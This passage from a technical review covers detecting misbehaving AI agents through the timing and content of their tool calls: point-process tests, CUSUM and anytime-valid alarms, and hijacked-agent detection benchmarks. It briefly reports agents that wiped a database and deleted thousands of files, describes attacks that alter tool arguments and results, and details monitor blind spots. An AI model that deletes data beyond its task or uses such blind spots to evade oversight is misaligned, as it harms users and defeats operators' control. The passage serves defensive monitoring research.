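| 0.5 min | 30 s | 0.34 | 29% |
| 1 min | 30 s | 0.48 | 38% |
| 1.05 min | 3 s | 0.068 | 6.6% |

The second 30-second gap is longer on the rescaled clock because two earlier calls had raised the intensity by then. Under a Poisson process with the same long-run rate of 0.5 per minute, the three-second gap would have a rescaled length of 0.025, and a gap that short or shorter would have a probability of 2.5%. The quick fourth call is less surprising under the Hawkes model because each call raises the chance of another soon after.

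If the agent instead stays silent for three minutes after the third call, the rescaled gap reaches 1.73, and a silence at least that long has a probability of about 18%. Bursts produce rescaled gaps close to zero, in the lower tail of the distribution, and long silences produce gaps in the upper tail. A monitor can check for both with a two-sided p-value, which is twice the smaller of the two tail probabilities.

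Given the theorem, checking any model only requires testing whether the rescaled gaps look like those of a unit-rate Poisson process. Brown and colleagues use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which rejects a model if its score, the same one used in the Enron study, is too high. A correct model scores below about $1.36/\sqrt{n}$ in 95% of cases, where $n$ is the number of gaps. This threshold is 0.04 for 1,000 gaps but 0.27 for 25, so the test can detect only large departures from the model in a typical agent session.

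Short sessions can also make the test reject a correct model, because they are missing long gaps. A five-minute record, for example, cannot contain a ten-minute gap. *An Adjustment to the Time-Rescaling Method* (Wiener, 2003) shows this effect and proposes a correction for recordings that are not much longer than the gaps in them.

### Why likelihood alone is a poor score

A monitor that instead flags only sessions with a low log-likelihood, which training already computes, will tend to miss fast bursts, because the probability density of the next call is highest immediately after the previous one. In the Hawkes example, the density of the fourth call is 1.24 per minute at three seconds and 0.046 per minute at three minutes, so the short gap has 27 times the likelihood of the long one. Log-likelihood therefore ranks the short gap as less unusual, even though a gap of three seconds or less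 is rarer than a gap of three minutes or more.

The ranking of sessions by log-likelihood can even depend on the unit of time. Suppose an agent normally makes calls as a Poisson process with a rate of two per minute, and two ten-minute sessions have 10 and 40 calls. Both are unusual, since the expected number is 20. With time in minutes, the log-likelihoods are −13.1 and 7.7, so the busy session looks more normal. With time in seconds, they are −54.0 and −156.0, so the quiet session looks more normal.

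*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) explains such failures by the difference between probable and typical outcomes. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but almost every real sequence has around 60 heads. Its test therefore flags likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low. In the Poisson example, this catches both sessions in either unit. It still misses a session whose 20 calls all come in the first minute, because under a constant rate the likelihood depends only on the number of calls.

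The best-known failure involves images. A model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave pictures of house numbers a higher likelihood than images like those it was trained on in about 94% of pairs, as recounted in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026). Researchers disagree about the cause. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) lists typicality, errors in the fitted model, and low-level features shared by different image sets.

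Kim and colleagues found that this kind of failure is rare in ordinary tables of data. On 47 such datasets, a plain likelihood score averaged an AUROC of 0.86, the highest of 14 methods. They attribute the difference to tables having fewer columns than images have pixels, and to columns being less correlated than pixels. Likelihood may therefore work well for agent sessions summarized as a few dozen counts. The finding may not extend to full sequences of several hundred calls, in which each call depends on earlier ones.

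Work on time series has also moved from likelihood to tests of fit. In *Anomaly detection in time-series via inductive biases in the latent space*, Baumgartner, de Souza da Silva and Urteaga (2026) train a network to convert normal measurements into values with a known distribution, then test whether new measurements, once converted, follow that distribution. Rescaled gaps between events can be tested in the same way.

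### Tests that overlook the number of events

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test also misses some kinds of anomalies. In *Detecting Anomalous Event Sequences with Temporal Point Processes*, Shchur, Türkmen and colleagues (2021) consider two versions of the test, one applied to the rescaled gaps between events and the other to the rescaled event times.

Suppose a session has a rescaled length of 40, so the model expected about 40 calls, but the agent made 20 calls in the first half and then stopped. The session then has 20 ordinary gaps and one of length 20. A gap that long has a probability of about two in a billion, but it is only one of 21 gaps, so it can shift their distribution by at most 1/21, or about 0.05. The test needs a difference of about 0.3 to reject the model.

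The version for event times would detect that all 20 calls fell in the first half. But it takes the number of calls as given and only checks whether they are evenly spread. It would not flag 20 calls spread evenly over the whole session, even though the probability of so few calls is only 0.04%.

Shchur and colleagues added a separate test of the number of events and combined the p-values. This fixed both blind spots but reduced accuracy in three of the four other situations they simulated.

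### The sum of squared spacings

Shchur and colleagues proposed a single statistic that responds to both the number of events and their spacing. If $V$ is the total rescaled length of the session and $N$ the number of events, it is

$$\psi = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{N+1} w_i^2$$

The last of the $N+1$ gaps runs from the final event to the end of the record, so a silence at the end counts too. If the model is right, each gap has mean 1 and variance 1, so its expected square is $1 + 1^2 = 2$. A long session has about $V$ gaps, so their squares add up to about $2V$, and dividing by $V$ gives a score of about 2. In short sessions, the end of the record cuts off the last gap, which lowers the expected score slightly. For $V = 10$, the score has a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.72.

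Here are some examples with a total rescaled length of 10.

| Rescaled gaps | $\psi$ |
|---|---|
| One gap of 10 (no events) | 10 |
| Nine gaps of 0.5 and one of 5.5 | 3.25 |
| Five gaps of 2 | 2 |
| Ten gaps of 1 | 1 |
| Forty gaps of 0.25 | 0.25 |

Squaring gives long gaps extra weight, so a burst followed by a silence scores high. Many events divide the session into small gaps, which lowers the score. For randomly placed events, the expected value is $2V/(N+2)$, which is 2.9 for five events and 0.9 for twenty when $V$ is 10. This dependence on $N$ is deliberate. An older statistic for testing even spacing, which Greenwood introduced in 1946, multiplies the sum by $N$ and so largely cancels the effect.

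For a log with several types of action, the method rescales the events of each type with that type's intensity. It then joins the streams end to end and computes one value of $\psi$ for the combined stream. A stretch with too many emails and too few file reads can therefore change the score even if the total number of calls is normal.

### Results on server logs

Shchur and colleagues tested the statistic on real software by running Sock Shop, a demonstration web shop made of several small services, and dividing the log of one service into 30-second windows. They trained a neural point process on about 14 hours of normal operation. They injected five kinds of network fault, each for ten minutes, during five more hours. The table shows the AUROC in percent. The likelihood test is two-sided, like that of Nalisnick and colleagues.

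| Fault | Kolmogorov-Smirnov, event times | Kolmogorov-Smirnov, gaps | Likelihood | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of packets corrupted | 57.4 | 62.1 | 75.9 | 95.5 |
| 10% of packets corrupted | 59.2 | 97.8 | 99.0 | 99.4 |
| 1% of packets duplicated | 81.1 | 82.8 | 88.1 | 90.9 |
| Delay in one service | 95.6 | 98.9 | 90.9 | 97.6 |
| Delay in all services | 99.8 | 94.7 | 96.1 | 99.6 |

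Of these scores, only the sum of squares stayed above 90 throughout. Its largest advantage was on the faintest fault, corruption of 1% of packets. Other tests did slightly better on delays.

These figures are less certain than they look because each fault contributed only 22 abnormal windows, all from a single ten-minute episode, which makes them closer to one incident than to 22 independent ones. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) later repeated the comparison on the same logs in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Event Sequences*. For 1% corruption, the likelihood score reached 90.9 and the sum of squares 95.0, so the gap shrank from 20 points to four. For the delay in one service, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on gaps fell from 98.9 to 47.5. Their neural model used a different family of gap distributions, which may explain part of the change, so the choice of model could matter as much as the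 choice of statistic.

The faults are also technical failures rather than attacks. They disturb every service that sends or receives the affected packets, whereas a compromised agent may change only a few of its actions.

### An agent stuck in a loop

The sum of squares is weak at detecting sequences that are too regular. If all the rescaled gaps have the same length $w$, then $\psi$ equals $w$. Zhang and colleagues point out that a sequence with equal gaps of 2 gets a value of 2, just like a normal sequence.

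An agent stuck in a loop can produce such a sequence, for example by checking the status of a failed job at fixed intervals. Under the Hawkes model, a steady loop with one call every $g$ minutes has rescaled gaps of $\mu g + n$, because each gap collects the background rate plus, from all earlier calls together, the full influence of one call. With the parameters of the example, this gives:

| Time between calls | Rescaled gap, and value of $\psi$ |
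|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0.61 |
| 2 minutes | 1 |
| 7 minutes | 2 |

The three-second loop makes 20 calls a minute, 40 times the agent's long-run rate. Yet once the loop is under way, each gap looks ordinary because earlier calls keep the intensity high. A rescaled gap of 0.61 or less has a probability of 46%. Only the score for the whole session reveals the loop, because the standard deviation of $\psi$ shrinks as the session grows. After about 160 calls, a value of 0.61 is almost five standard deviations below normal. The seven-minute loop does not stand out by this score, no matter how long it continues.

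Zhang and colleagues address this weakness with a detector called CADES, which uses two scores. The first compares the rescaled event times with a uniform distribution, and the second compares the gaps between them with an exponential distribution. For each score, CADES smooths the observed values into a curve and measures how far it is from the expected one. The second score detects a steady loop because the gaps are all about the same length, whereas an exponential distribution would spread them out. The first score is better at detecting a session that stops early. CADES calculates a two-sided p-value for each score and doubles the smaller one to correct for running two tests.

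In simulations with evenly spaced events, CADES did much better than the sum of squares. On the server logs its lead was small, for example 96.5 against 95.0 for 1% corruption. There is more reason to use CADES for monitoring agents, because software loops often produce regularly timed events. But harmless agents also check jobs at fixed intervals, so the monitor needs a baseline for how regular normal sessions are.

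### Calibration on normal sessions

An analyst could simulate thousands of sessions from the fitted model and flag a real session if its score would be rare among them, but this would often flag normal sessions. It tests whether the session came from the model, and no model fits agent logs perfectly. A Hawkes process, for example, allows a second call immediately after the first, but an agent that waits for each result never makes one.

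Shchur and colleagues therefore judge how unusual a new session is by comparing the model's score for it with the model's scores for real normal sessions. They note that Nalisnick and colleagues had already found this to work better for image likelihoods, but without a clear explanation of why.

The comparison sessions should be ones the model was not trained on. A flexible model fits its training sessions a little too well, so their scores are less extreme than those of new normal sessions, and using them for comparison makes the monitor raise too many false alarms. Shchur and colleagues used the training sessions for comparison, and when Zhang and colleagues tested that approach on the server logs, its false-positive rate was far above the target. CADES, which sets aside half of the normal data for calibration, stayed at or below the target on average.

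With $n$ held-out sessions that have scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the two-sided p-value of a new session with score $s$ is

$$p = 2\min\left(\frac{1 + \#\{s_i \ge s\}}{n+1},\; \frac{1 + \#\{s_i \le s\}}{n+1}\right)$$

where # stands for the number of sessions that meet the condition. If 4 of 999 held-out sessions score at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 2 × 5/1,000, or 1%. When the new session is normal and comparable to the held-out ones, a threshold of 1% flags it with a probability of at most 1%, even if the model is poor. A poor model costs recall instead, because the scores of normal sessions then vary so much that attacks no longer stand out.

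The number of held-out sessions limits how strict the threshold can be. With $n$ held-out sessions, the smallest possible p-value is $2/(n+1)$, so a monitor needs at least 199 sessions before it can flag anything at the 1% level. CADES needs 399 because it runs two tests. The false-positive guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of held-out sessions, and an unlucky set can give a higher rate. Zhang and colleagues derive a stronger guarantee for the particular set in use. By their formula, a monitor that multiplies every p-value by 1.5 for safety still needs more than 2,000 held-out sessions, about half of *TraceLab*, to be 90% confident of a false-positive rate below 5%.

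The held-out sessions must also be normal. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Information Operations Users via Behavioral and Language Patterns* (2026) studies accounts that take part in online influence campaigns. Some of these accounts are hidden in the training data and weaken the point process, so the paper proposes adjusting the point process's scores with a language model's assessment. Attacks hidden in the held-out sessions cause a similar problem in calibration by raising the p-values of new attacks. If 10 of 999 held-out sessions are undetected attacks with the highest scores, a new attack that scores lower than all 10 cannot get a p-value below 2.2%. A company that has never reviewed its agents' logs can't rule out such hidden attacks.

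### Single events, and events that fail to occur

A single bad action can have little effect on the score of a whole session. Adding one email to a session with a rescaled length of 10 lowers $\psi$ by only about 0.2 on average, no matter how unexpected the email was. In *Event Outlier Detection in Continuous Time*, Liu and Hauskrecht (2021) developed scores for local anomalies, both events that should not have occurred and expected events that did not occur.

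For an unexpected event, the score is the intensity of that type of event at that moment, and lower values are more suspicious. To justify this, they assume that normal events arrive with intensity $\lambda_0(t)$ and abnormal ones independently with intensity $\lambda_1$. The probability that a given event is abnormal is then

$$\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_0(t) + \lambda_1}$$

Suppose abnormal emails occur at a rate of $\lambda_1 = 0.001$ per minute. If an email arrives when the normal intensity is 0.1 per minute, the probability that it is abnormal is 1%. If the normal intensity is 0.0001, the probability is 91%. Calculating these probabilities requires an estimate of $\lambda_1$, but ranking events by suspicion does not, provided $\lambda_1$ doesn't vary too much. The ranking also doesn't depend on the unit of time, unlike a ranking of whole sessions by likelihood.

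For a missing event, the score is the intensity integrated over the time without that event, which is the rescaled gap so far. The analyst can apply it to one type of action while the agent continues with others. If the expected number of test runs since the last edit is three and the agent has made none, the probability of this under the model is $e^{-3}$, or about 5%. The score could help detect a coding agent that stops running tests, or a machine on which someone has disabled the logging hooks.

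If the model is right, a threshold of 4.6 on this score flags 1% of normal gaps, because $e^{-4.6}$ is about 0.01. In the Hawkes example, the agent would reach this threshold if it stayed silent for 17 minutes after its third call. A rate of 1% per gap is high for a whole session, because a normal session with 25 gaps has about a 22% chance of at least one false flag.

The fitted intensities can be wrong, so single-event scores need calibration too. *Distribution-Free Conformal Joint Prediction Regions for Neural Marked Temporal Point Processes* (2024) uses held-out data to build a set of times and marks that should contain the next event with a chosen probability. A monitor could flag events that fall outside this set.

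Liu and Hauskrecht tested their scores on intensive care records, where the events were medications and laboratory tests. They added abnormal events at random and removed some real ones, each at a rate of about 10% of normal events. The simple method in the table uses only the length of the gap, while the neural point process also uses related events, such as a blood test before a dose of potassium.

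| Event | Unexpected: gap length | Unexpected: point process | Missing: gap length | Missing: point process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood-clotting test | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Calcium | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Potassium | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Norepinephrine | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.83 |

The figures are AUROCs. For the three medications, gap length alone was almost useless for finding missing doses, because a long gap is normal for a patient who no longer needs the drug. The point process could account for the patient's recent history.

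They also ran the method on the original records and, for each type of event, checked the three highest-scoring missing events and the three highest-scoring unexpected ones. Of the 12 missing events, 9 were clinically relevant and one was probably relevant. Of the 12 unexpected events, only 4 were relevant and 2 were probably relevant. Some of the false alarms occurred because a medication's schedule had changed. In another case, a blood value had dropped enough for the doctors to act, but the model's input recorded it only as normal.

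An agent monitor could make the same mistakes. If a user changes an agent's instructions, a model that only receives tool calls may score the agent's next actions as unusual. Including user requests and approvals as events would help here too, even without their text.

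## Raising an alarm while the agent is still running

A whole session can be scored only after it ends, and by then the damage may be permanent. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports that an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped the database in nine seconds. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, describes a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. To stop an agent in time, a monitor has to decide after every event whether to raise an alarm.

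A monitor could recompute the session's p-value after each event and raise an alarm once the value falls below 5%, but each check gives a normal session another chance to trigger a false alarm. If the test statistic follows a Gaussian distribution, ten evenly spaced checks of the accumulating data raise the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 19%, 100 checks raise it to about 37%, and it approaches 100% as the number of checks grows without limit.

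### The CUSUM rule

E. S. Page published the standard solution, the cumulative sum or CUSUM rule, in 1954. Suppose the intensity is $\lambda_0$ during normal behavior and $\lambda_1$ after a change. If the change happened at time $\tau$, the evidence for it at time $t$ is the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods since then:

$$\ell_{\tau,t} = \sum_{\tau < t_i \le t} \log\frac{\lambda_1(t_i)}{\lambda_0(t_i)} - \int_\tau^t \big(\lambda_1(s) - \lambda_0(s)\big)\,ds$$

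Since $\tau$ is unknown, the monitor uses the value that maximizes the evidence. The resulting sum $S$ can't be negative, because the evidence for a change at the present moment is always zero. When $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_1$ don't depend on $\tau$, the monitor only has to store the current value of $S$. It adds $\log(\lambda_1/\lambda_0)$ at each event, subtracts the integral of $\lambda_1 - \lambda_0$ between events, and resets $S$ to zero whenever it would become negative. It raises an alarm when $S$ reaches a threshold $b$.

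Suppose an agent normally makes 30 calls an hour as a Poisson process, and the monitor looks for a rise to 90. Each call adds $\log 3 = 1.10$ to the log-likelihood ratio, and each minute subtracts 1.00, the difference between 1.5 and 0.5 calls per minute.

| Minutes since the previous call | $S$ just before the call | $S$ just after |
|---|---|---|
| (first call) | 0 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.70 |
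| 3 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 2.00 |

At the normal rate, calls add 0.55 per minute on average, so $S$ tends to fall by 0.45 per minute and stays near zero. At 90 calls an hour, it rises by 0.65 per minute and reaches a threshold of 8 in about 12 minutes, or 18 calls, long after the agents in the two incidents had finished.

*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, defines the usual measures of an alarm rule. The average run length is the mean time until a false alarm if nothing ever changes, and the detection delay is the mean time from a change to the alarm, given that no alarm came earlier. Lorden proved in 1971 that when false alarms must be very rare, no rule has a substantially shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. The proof assumes that the behavior before and after the change is known.

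In the example, the average run length is about 158 hours, or nearly a week of continuous work. Raising the threshold by 1 multiplies the run length by about 2.7 but adds only 1.5 minutes to the delay. A company with 200 such agents running all day would get about 30 false alarms a day at a threshold of 8. A threshold of 11.4 would reduce this to one a day, with a delay of about 18 minutes. The best threshold depends on how much harm missed attacks and false alarms cause.

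These figures hold only if the calls follow a Poisson process. The agent in the Hawkes example also averages 30 calls an hour, but in bursts, so by a rough estimate this monitor would raise a false alarm every few hours. To fix this, the monitor can use the fitted Hawkes intensity as $\lambda_0(t)$ and test for a tripling of it. Each call still adds 1.10, but the monitor now subtracts twice the rescaled gap. If the model is right, false alarms are again about 4,700 calls apart on average.

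El Karoui, Loisel and Salhi (2017), in *Minimax optimality in robust detection of a disorder time*, study proportional changes of this kind for a process whose normal rate varies at random. They measure the detection delay and the time between false alarms in events instead of hours, which suits agents that work at very different speeds.

### The smallest change a monitor can detect

For a Poisson process, the evidence after a change grows at an average rate of

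$$\lambda_1 \log\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_0} - (\lambda_1 - \lambda_0)$$

The approximate delay is the threshold divided by this rate. The table shows this delay for a normal rate of 30 calls an hour and a threshold of 8, with the monitor tuned to the exact change.

| Extra calls per hour | Evidence per hour | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 38.9 | 12 minutes |
| 30 | 11.6 | 41 minutes |
| 10 | 1.51 | 5 hours |
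| 1 | 0.0165 | 20 days |

For small changes, the evidence grows with the square of the change, so a change one tenth as large takes about a hundred times as long to detect. A lower threshold would shorten the delay in the last row, where false alarms are extremely rare. But even if the operator accepts one false alarm a week, as in the first example, one extra call an hour still takes about two days to detect. These delays assume ideal conditions, in which the monitor knows both rates exactly and the change lasts until the alarm.

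A change that soon ends may never become detectable. Brandenberger, Mossel and Sridhar (2025), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Point Processes*, consider a constant rate $B$ that jumps by $A$, after which the increase decays exponentially. They prove that when $B$ is large and $A$ is far below $\sqrt{B}$, no method can reliably detect the jump, because it is smaller than the normal variation in the counts. If a company pools the calls of 200 agents that each make 30 calls an hour, $B$ is 6,000 and $\sqrt{B}$ is about 77. A burst by one agent that adds 20 calls and fades within about an hour would be undetectable in the pooled stream, though it might stand out in that agent's own log.

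Leaking a customer list may take only one extra email, and a single shell command can delete any number of files, so the total rate of calls is almost useless for detecting such actions. Specific marks help more. If agents normally delete a database once in 1,000 hours and the monitor tests for a rate of three deletions an hour, a single deletion adds $\log 3{,}000 = 8.0$ to the monitor's score and triggers the alarm at once. The monitor is then in effect flagging every database deletion, and the alarm still comes too late if the call has already run.

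Rare harmful actions need to be checked individually before they run. Hooks like Cursor's let software block a shell command or ask a person to approve it. An event model is better suited to changes that build up over many calls, such as a runaway loop or a long series of file reads.

Direct checks can also be applied to the results of tool calls. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested whether each result had a form that the tool can return. This check flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs. It caught only 46% of the runs with corrupted content, but 215 of its 218 detections came within one step of the fault.

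### A CUSUM rule for Hawkes networks

In a team of agents, which agents trigger which others may change even if each agent's own rate of actions hardly does. *Sequential Change-Point Detection for Mutually Exciting Point Processes* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2021) develops a CUSUM procedure for this case. The procedure models normal behavior as a multivariate Hawkes process and tests for a change in how strongly the nodes, here the agents, influence each other.

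Wang and colleagues keep a separate running sum for each possible time of change, because the intensity after a change depends on which events came after it. They prove that these times can be limited to the start of the record and the moments just after events. To limit memory use, the procedure ignores the influence of events older than a fixed span and keeps only the strongest of the older candidate change times. With an exponential kernel, a span of twice the memory time $1/\beta$ preserved 86% of the influence and gave nearly the same results as the full calculation. A span of one memory time preserved 63% and distorted the sum enough to risk false alarms.

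They also prove that the average number of events before a false alarm is at least about $e^b/2$. For a threshold of $b = 8$, this is 1,490 events, or 50 hours at 30 calls an hour. The true figure can be much higher, as in the Poisson example, where it was 158 hours. They expect the delay to follow the same formula as for simpler processes, the threshold divided by the average growth of the evidence, but leave the full proof to future work.

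Wang and colleagues tested CUSUM on simulated networks of 8 and 100 nodes in which new influences appeared. They compared it with three methods that use a sliding window. The generalized likelihood ratio refits the influences in each window and measures how much better they explain the events than the normal ones do. The score test measures whether a small change to the normal parameters would improve the fit. The simplest method only counts events. When all four methods had the same time between false alarms, CUSUM had the shortest detection delays, followed by the score test, the generalized likelihood ratio and the count. The table shows how many seconds each method took to process a record of 50,000 time units on a personal computer.

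| Network | CUSUM | Generalized ratio | Score test | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 nodes | 1.5 | 37.1 | 3.0 | 0.05 |
| 100 nodes | 1.3 | 54.9 | 12.7 | 0.03 |

However, CUSUM had an advantage because Wang and colleagues gave it the true parameters after the change. It remained ahead when they doubled or halved the assumed strength of the new influences, or got some of the connections wrong. When the assumed connections were unrelated to the real ones, it could fail to detect the change.

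Errors in the normal model can instead cause false alarms. In a simulation of 80 neurons, inaccurate estimates made the sum rise before anything had changed, which would have set off alarms constantly. Wang and colleagues corrected this by subtracting an extra 0.2 at each update. Monitors designed to detect small changes are especially vulnerable to such errors. In the Poisson example, the sum for a monitor set to detect a rise from 30 to 40 calls an hour will drift upward during normal work if the true normal rate is 35. For a monitor set to detect a rise to 90, the sum will not drift upward unless the normal rate exceeds about 54.

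### When the changed behavior is unknown

An operator rarely knows how a misbehaving agent will act. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a change can come from the prompts, the model, the tools or the safety policy, among other sources. One option is to tune the monitor to the smallest change that would matter.

Another option, which Wang and colleagues suggest, is to run several detectors in parallel, for example one for a rise in all calls, one for a rise in emails and one for silence. Which detector raises the alarm is a clue to what happened. Running more detectors causes more false alarms, but raising the threshold by the natural logarithm of the number of detectors roughly compensates. With ten detectors, this adds 2.3 to the threshold and 3.6 minutes to the delay in the 90-call example.

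The generalized likelihood ratio estimates the changed behavior from a window of recent events, so it doesn't need a list of alternatives. *Online Detection Of Supply Chain Network Disruptions* (2022) recommends it for unexpected changes, and CUSUM when the operator can estimate the changed parameters in advance. The window has to be long enough to contain the change but short enough to avoid a long delay. Refitting also takes a lot of computing time. The score test avoids refitting, but Wang and colleagues found it numerically unstable for large networks.

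Brandenberger and colleagues extend the trend of the events in a short window to predict the number in the next one, and report a change if the actual count differs too much. Their method doesn't require a fitted model of normal or changed behavior. They prove that it can detect jumps far larger than $\sqrt{B}$ when the normal rate changes smoothly. An agent's normal rate often changes abruptly, because a new user request can start a burst within seconds, and nothing in the method would distinguish such a harmless jump from an anomaly.

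### Tests that remain valid at any time

Some newer methods instead limit the chance that a normal session will ever raise a false alarm, however often the monitor checks. They use an e-process, a running measure of evidence that the agent is behaving abnormally. It starts at 1, and if the agent behaves normally, its expected value is at most 1 whenever the monitor stops. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of it ever reaching $1/\alpha$ in a normal session is at most $\alpha$. For example, if the monitor raises an alarm when the e-process reaches 100, a normal session has at most a 1% chance of triggering it.

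The likelihood ratio between a changed and a normal Poisson process has this property. Lindon and Kallus (2024), in *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes*, average it over many possible changes in the rate, so the monitor doesn't have to choose one. In the simplest version, if the normal model predicts $L$ events so far and $n$ have occurred, the evidence is

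$$M = \frac{n!\; e^{L}}{(1+L)^{n+1}}$$

Suppose an agent with a normal rate of 30 calls an hour makes 90 an hour from the start of its session. After ten minutes it has made 15 calls instead of the expected 5, and $M$ is 69. After twelve minutes it has made 18 instead of 6, and $M$ is 227, so the alarm comes at about the same time as with CUSUM. Lindon and Kallus report that a large streaming company uses their methods to monitor all its live experiments. In one, a faulty update crashed video playback, and the test detected the rise in support calls almost immediately.

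The formula treats the whole session as one sample, so a long normal period slows detection of a later change. If the same rise begins after 100 hours of normal work, $M$ takes about four hours to reach 100. *E-detectors* (2022) solves this by starting a new e-process at every step and taking either their sum or a CUSUM-style maximum. This controls the average time between false alarms. A monitor can instead keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a fixed limit, but then later changes take longer to detect. For agents with short sessions, restarting the test with each session is simpler.

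The guarantee depends on the model of normal behavior being correct. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) relaxes this requirement by letting the operator specify a range of normal behavior instead of one exact model. The limit on false alarms then holds for every process within the range. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) uses an e-process to check, after each retrieval or tool call, whether a tool-using agent's risk has exceeded an acceptable level. An alarm can stop the agent, send the case to a person, or make the agent retrieve its information again.

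### Alarms in short agent runs

A monitor can also set its threshold directly from held-out normal runs. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) record the highest value the running score reached in each run and place the threshold near the top of these maxima. This accounts for checking the score repeatedly during a run, and it works with any score, including CUSUM. By their formula, 230 normal runs are enough to be 90% confident of a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, provided future runs resemble them.

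They tested the method on agents solving mathematical problems and answering questions. A second model judged each step, and an alarm meant the agent would probably give a wrong answer. On one set of questions, they allowed false alarms in 40% of successful runs.

| Rule | Failing runs caught | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if the judge's estimate of success falls below 40% | 84% | 60% |
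| Threshold from the maxima of the judge's scores | 36% | 12% |
| Same, with scores converted to likelihood ratios | 78% | 31% |

The likelihood ratios made the method much more sensitive, but learning them required examples of failing runs, which a security team may not have. False-alarm rates this high may be acceptable for saving computing time on hopeless runs, but a security team could not investigate so many alarms.

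Many agent failures leave little time to accumulate evidence. Dubey applied CUSUM to the prediction errors of a small neural network that tracked agents' text, confidence and actions. In 1,002 runs with injected faults, this detected more faults than judging each step separately, by 40 percentage points when at least nine steps remained after the fault but by only 9 points when three or fewer remained. On an outside benchmark, 61% of failures ended within three steps, and the monitor caught none of them. It caught 51% of those with at least nine steps, but these were only 7% of all failures.

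The thresholds also failed to carry over between models. A threshold that Dubey set on runs of a Qwen model flagged 75% of healthy runs when used on a Llama model doing the same tasks. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a CUSUM rule developed on GPT-4o mini caught only 6 of 18 drifting conversations with a Llama model and 1 of 18 with a Gemma model. An operator who switches an agent to a new model therefore has to collect new normal runs before relying on the alarm.

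## What detectors have achieved on AI agent logs

No published study appears to have fitted a Hawkes process or a neural point process to agents' tool-call logs to detect misbehavior. Wang and colleagues classify nine of the 90 studies in their survey as anomaly detection, and describe none of the nine as a point process. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audits eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or anomalous agents. These detectors use rules, graphs, sequences of calls or language models, and the audit mentions none that models when events occur. Outside detection, Deng and colleagues used a Hawkes process to simulate agents, and Eziz used self-excitation only as an idea for interpreting reply times on Moltbook.

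The word "temporal" in this field's paper titles can be misleading because it usually refers to the order of actions. For example, the rules in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) can restrict an agent's next action, but they measure time in actions rather than seconds.

The evidence for event models is therefore indirect. Existing experiments show which parts of a log help to detect which failures.

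| What goes wrong | What could reveal it |
|---|---|
| The agent loops, launches runaway activity or attacks other systems at machine speed | Rate and timing |
| The agent gives up early | Number of events |
| The agent uses an unusual tool, or skips or reorders steps | Marks and their order |
| The agent writes to the wrong recipient or opens the wrong file | Content |

### Metadata against content

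*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) directly compared metadata and content for detecting attacks. Its main dataset, RAS-Eval, contains 605 benign and 3,797 attacked sessions from 80 tasks, such as managing files and searching the web. In 82% of the attacks, the attacker changed both the arguments of tool calls and the results returned, and in the rest only one of the two.

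The metadata consisted of the tool's name, the length of its response and a hash of the arguments, which is a number computed from their text. Identical arguments always give the same hash, but the hash does not reveal the text. Zavrak represented the content with text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a small language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each call had one embedding for its arguments and one for its response. The detectors learned from labeled benign and attacked sessions.

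| Information | Detector | AUROC on unseen tasks | AUROC with a random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Graph neural network | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Content | Graph neural network | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Content | Ensemble of decision trees | 0.975 | not reported |

The graph network connects each call to the next one and to any call that uses its result. This structure added little. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, reached 0.92 on the averages and maxima of the embeddings, so most of the signal was in the text.

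The last two columns differ because a random split puts sessions from the same task in both the training and the test data. Each task uses its own set of tools, so a detector can memorize what each task normally looks like instead of learning what attacks have in common. The argument hash may make this easier, since different models often make some identical calls on the same task, and an attacker who changes an argument also changes the hash. This knowledge did not help on unseen tasks, where the AUROC for metadata was 26 points lower. The lower AUROC is imprecise, with a standard deviation of 0.11 over three runs.

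Memorization can be useful when a company's agents run the same twenty jobs every night, and the random split is closer to that situation. The figure for unseen tasks is more realistic for an assistant that gets new requests all day.

Zavrak's metadata contained no times, so the experiment did not test an event model. It still suggests a limit for such models, because replacing a file path or a returned value mostly leaves the number, type and order of calls unchanged, and would probably have little effect on the time between them.

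Some of these attacks were hard to find even when the detector could use content. In one test run, the graph network caught 37% of the 57 attacks that changed only arguments, because swapping one identifier for another barely changes an embedding. It caught 82% of the attacks that changed only results and 87% of those that changed both.

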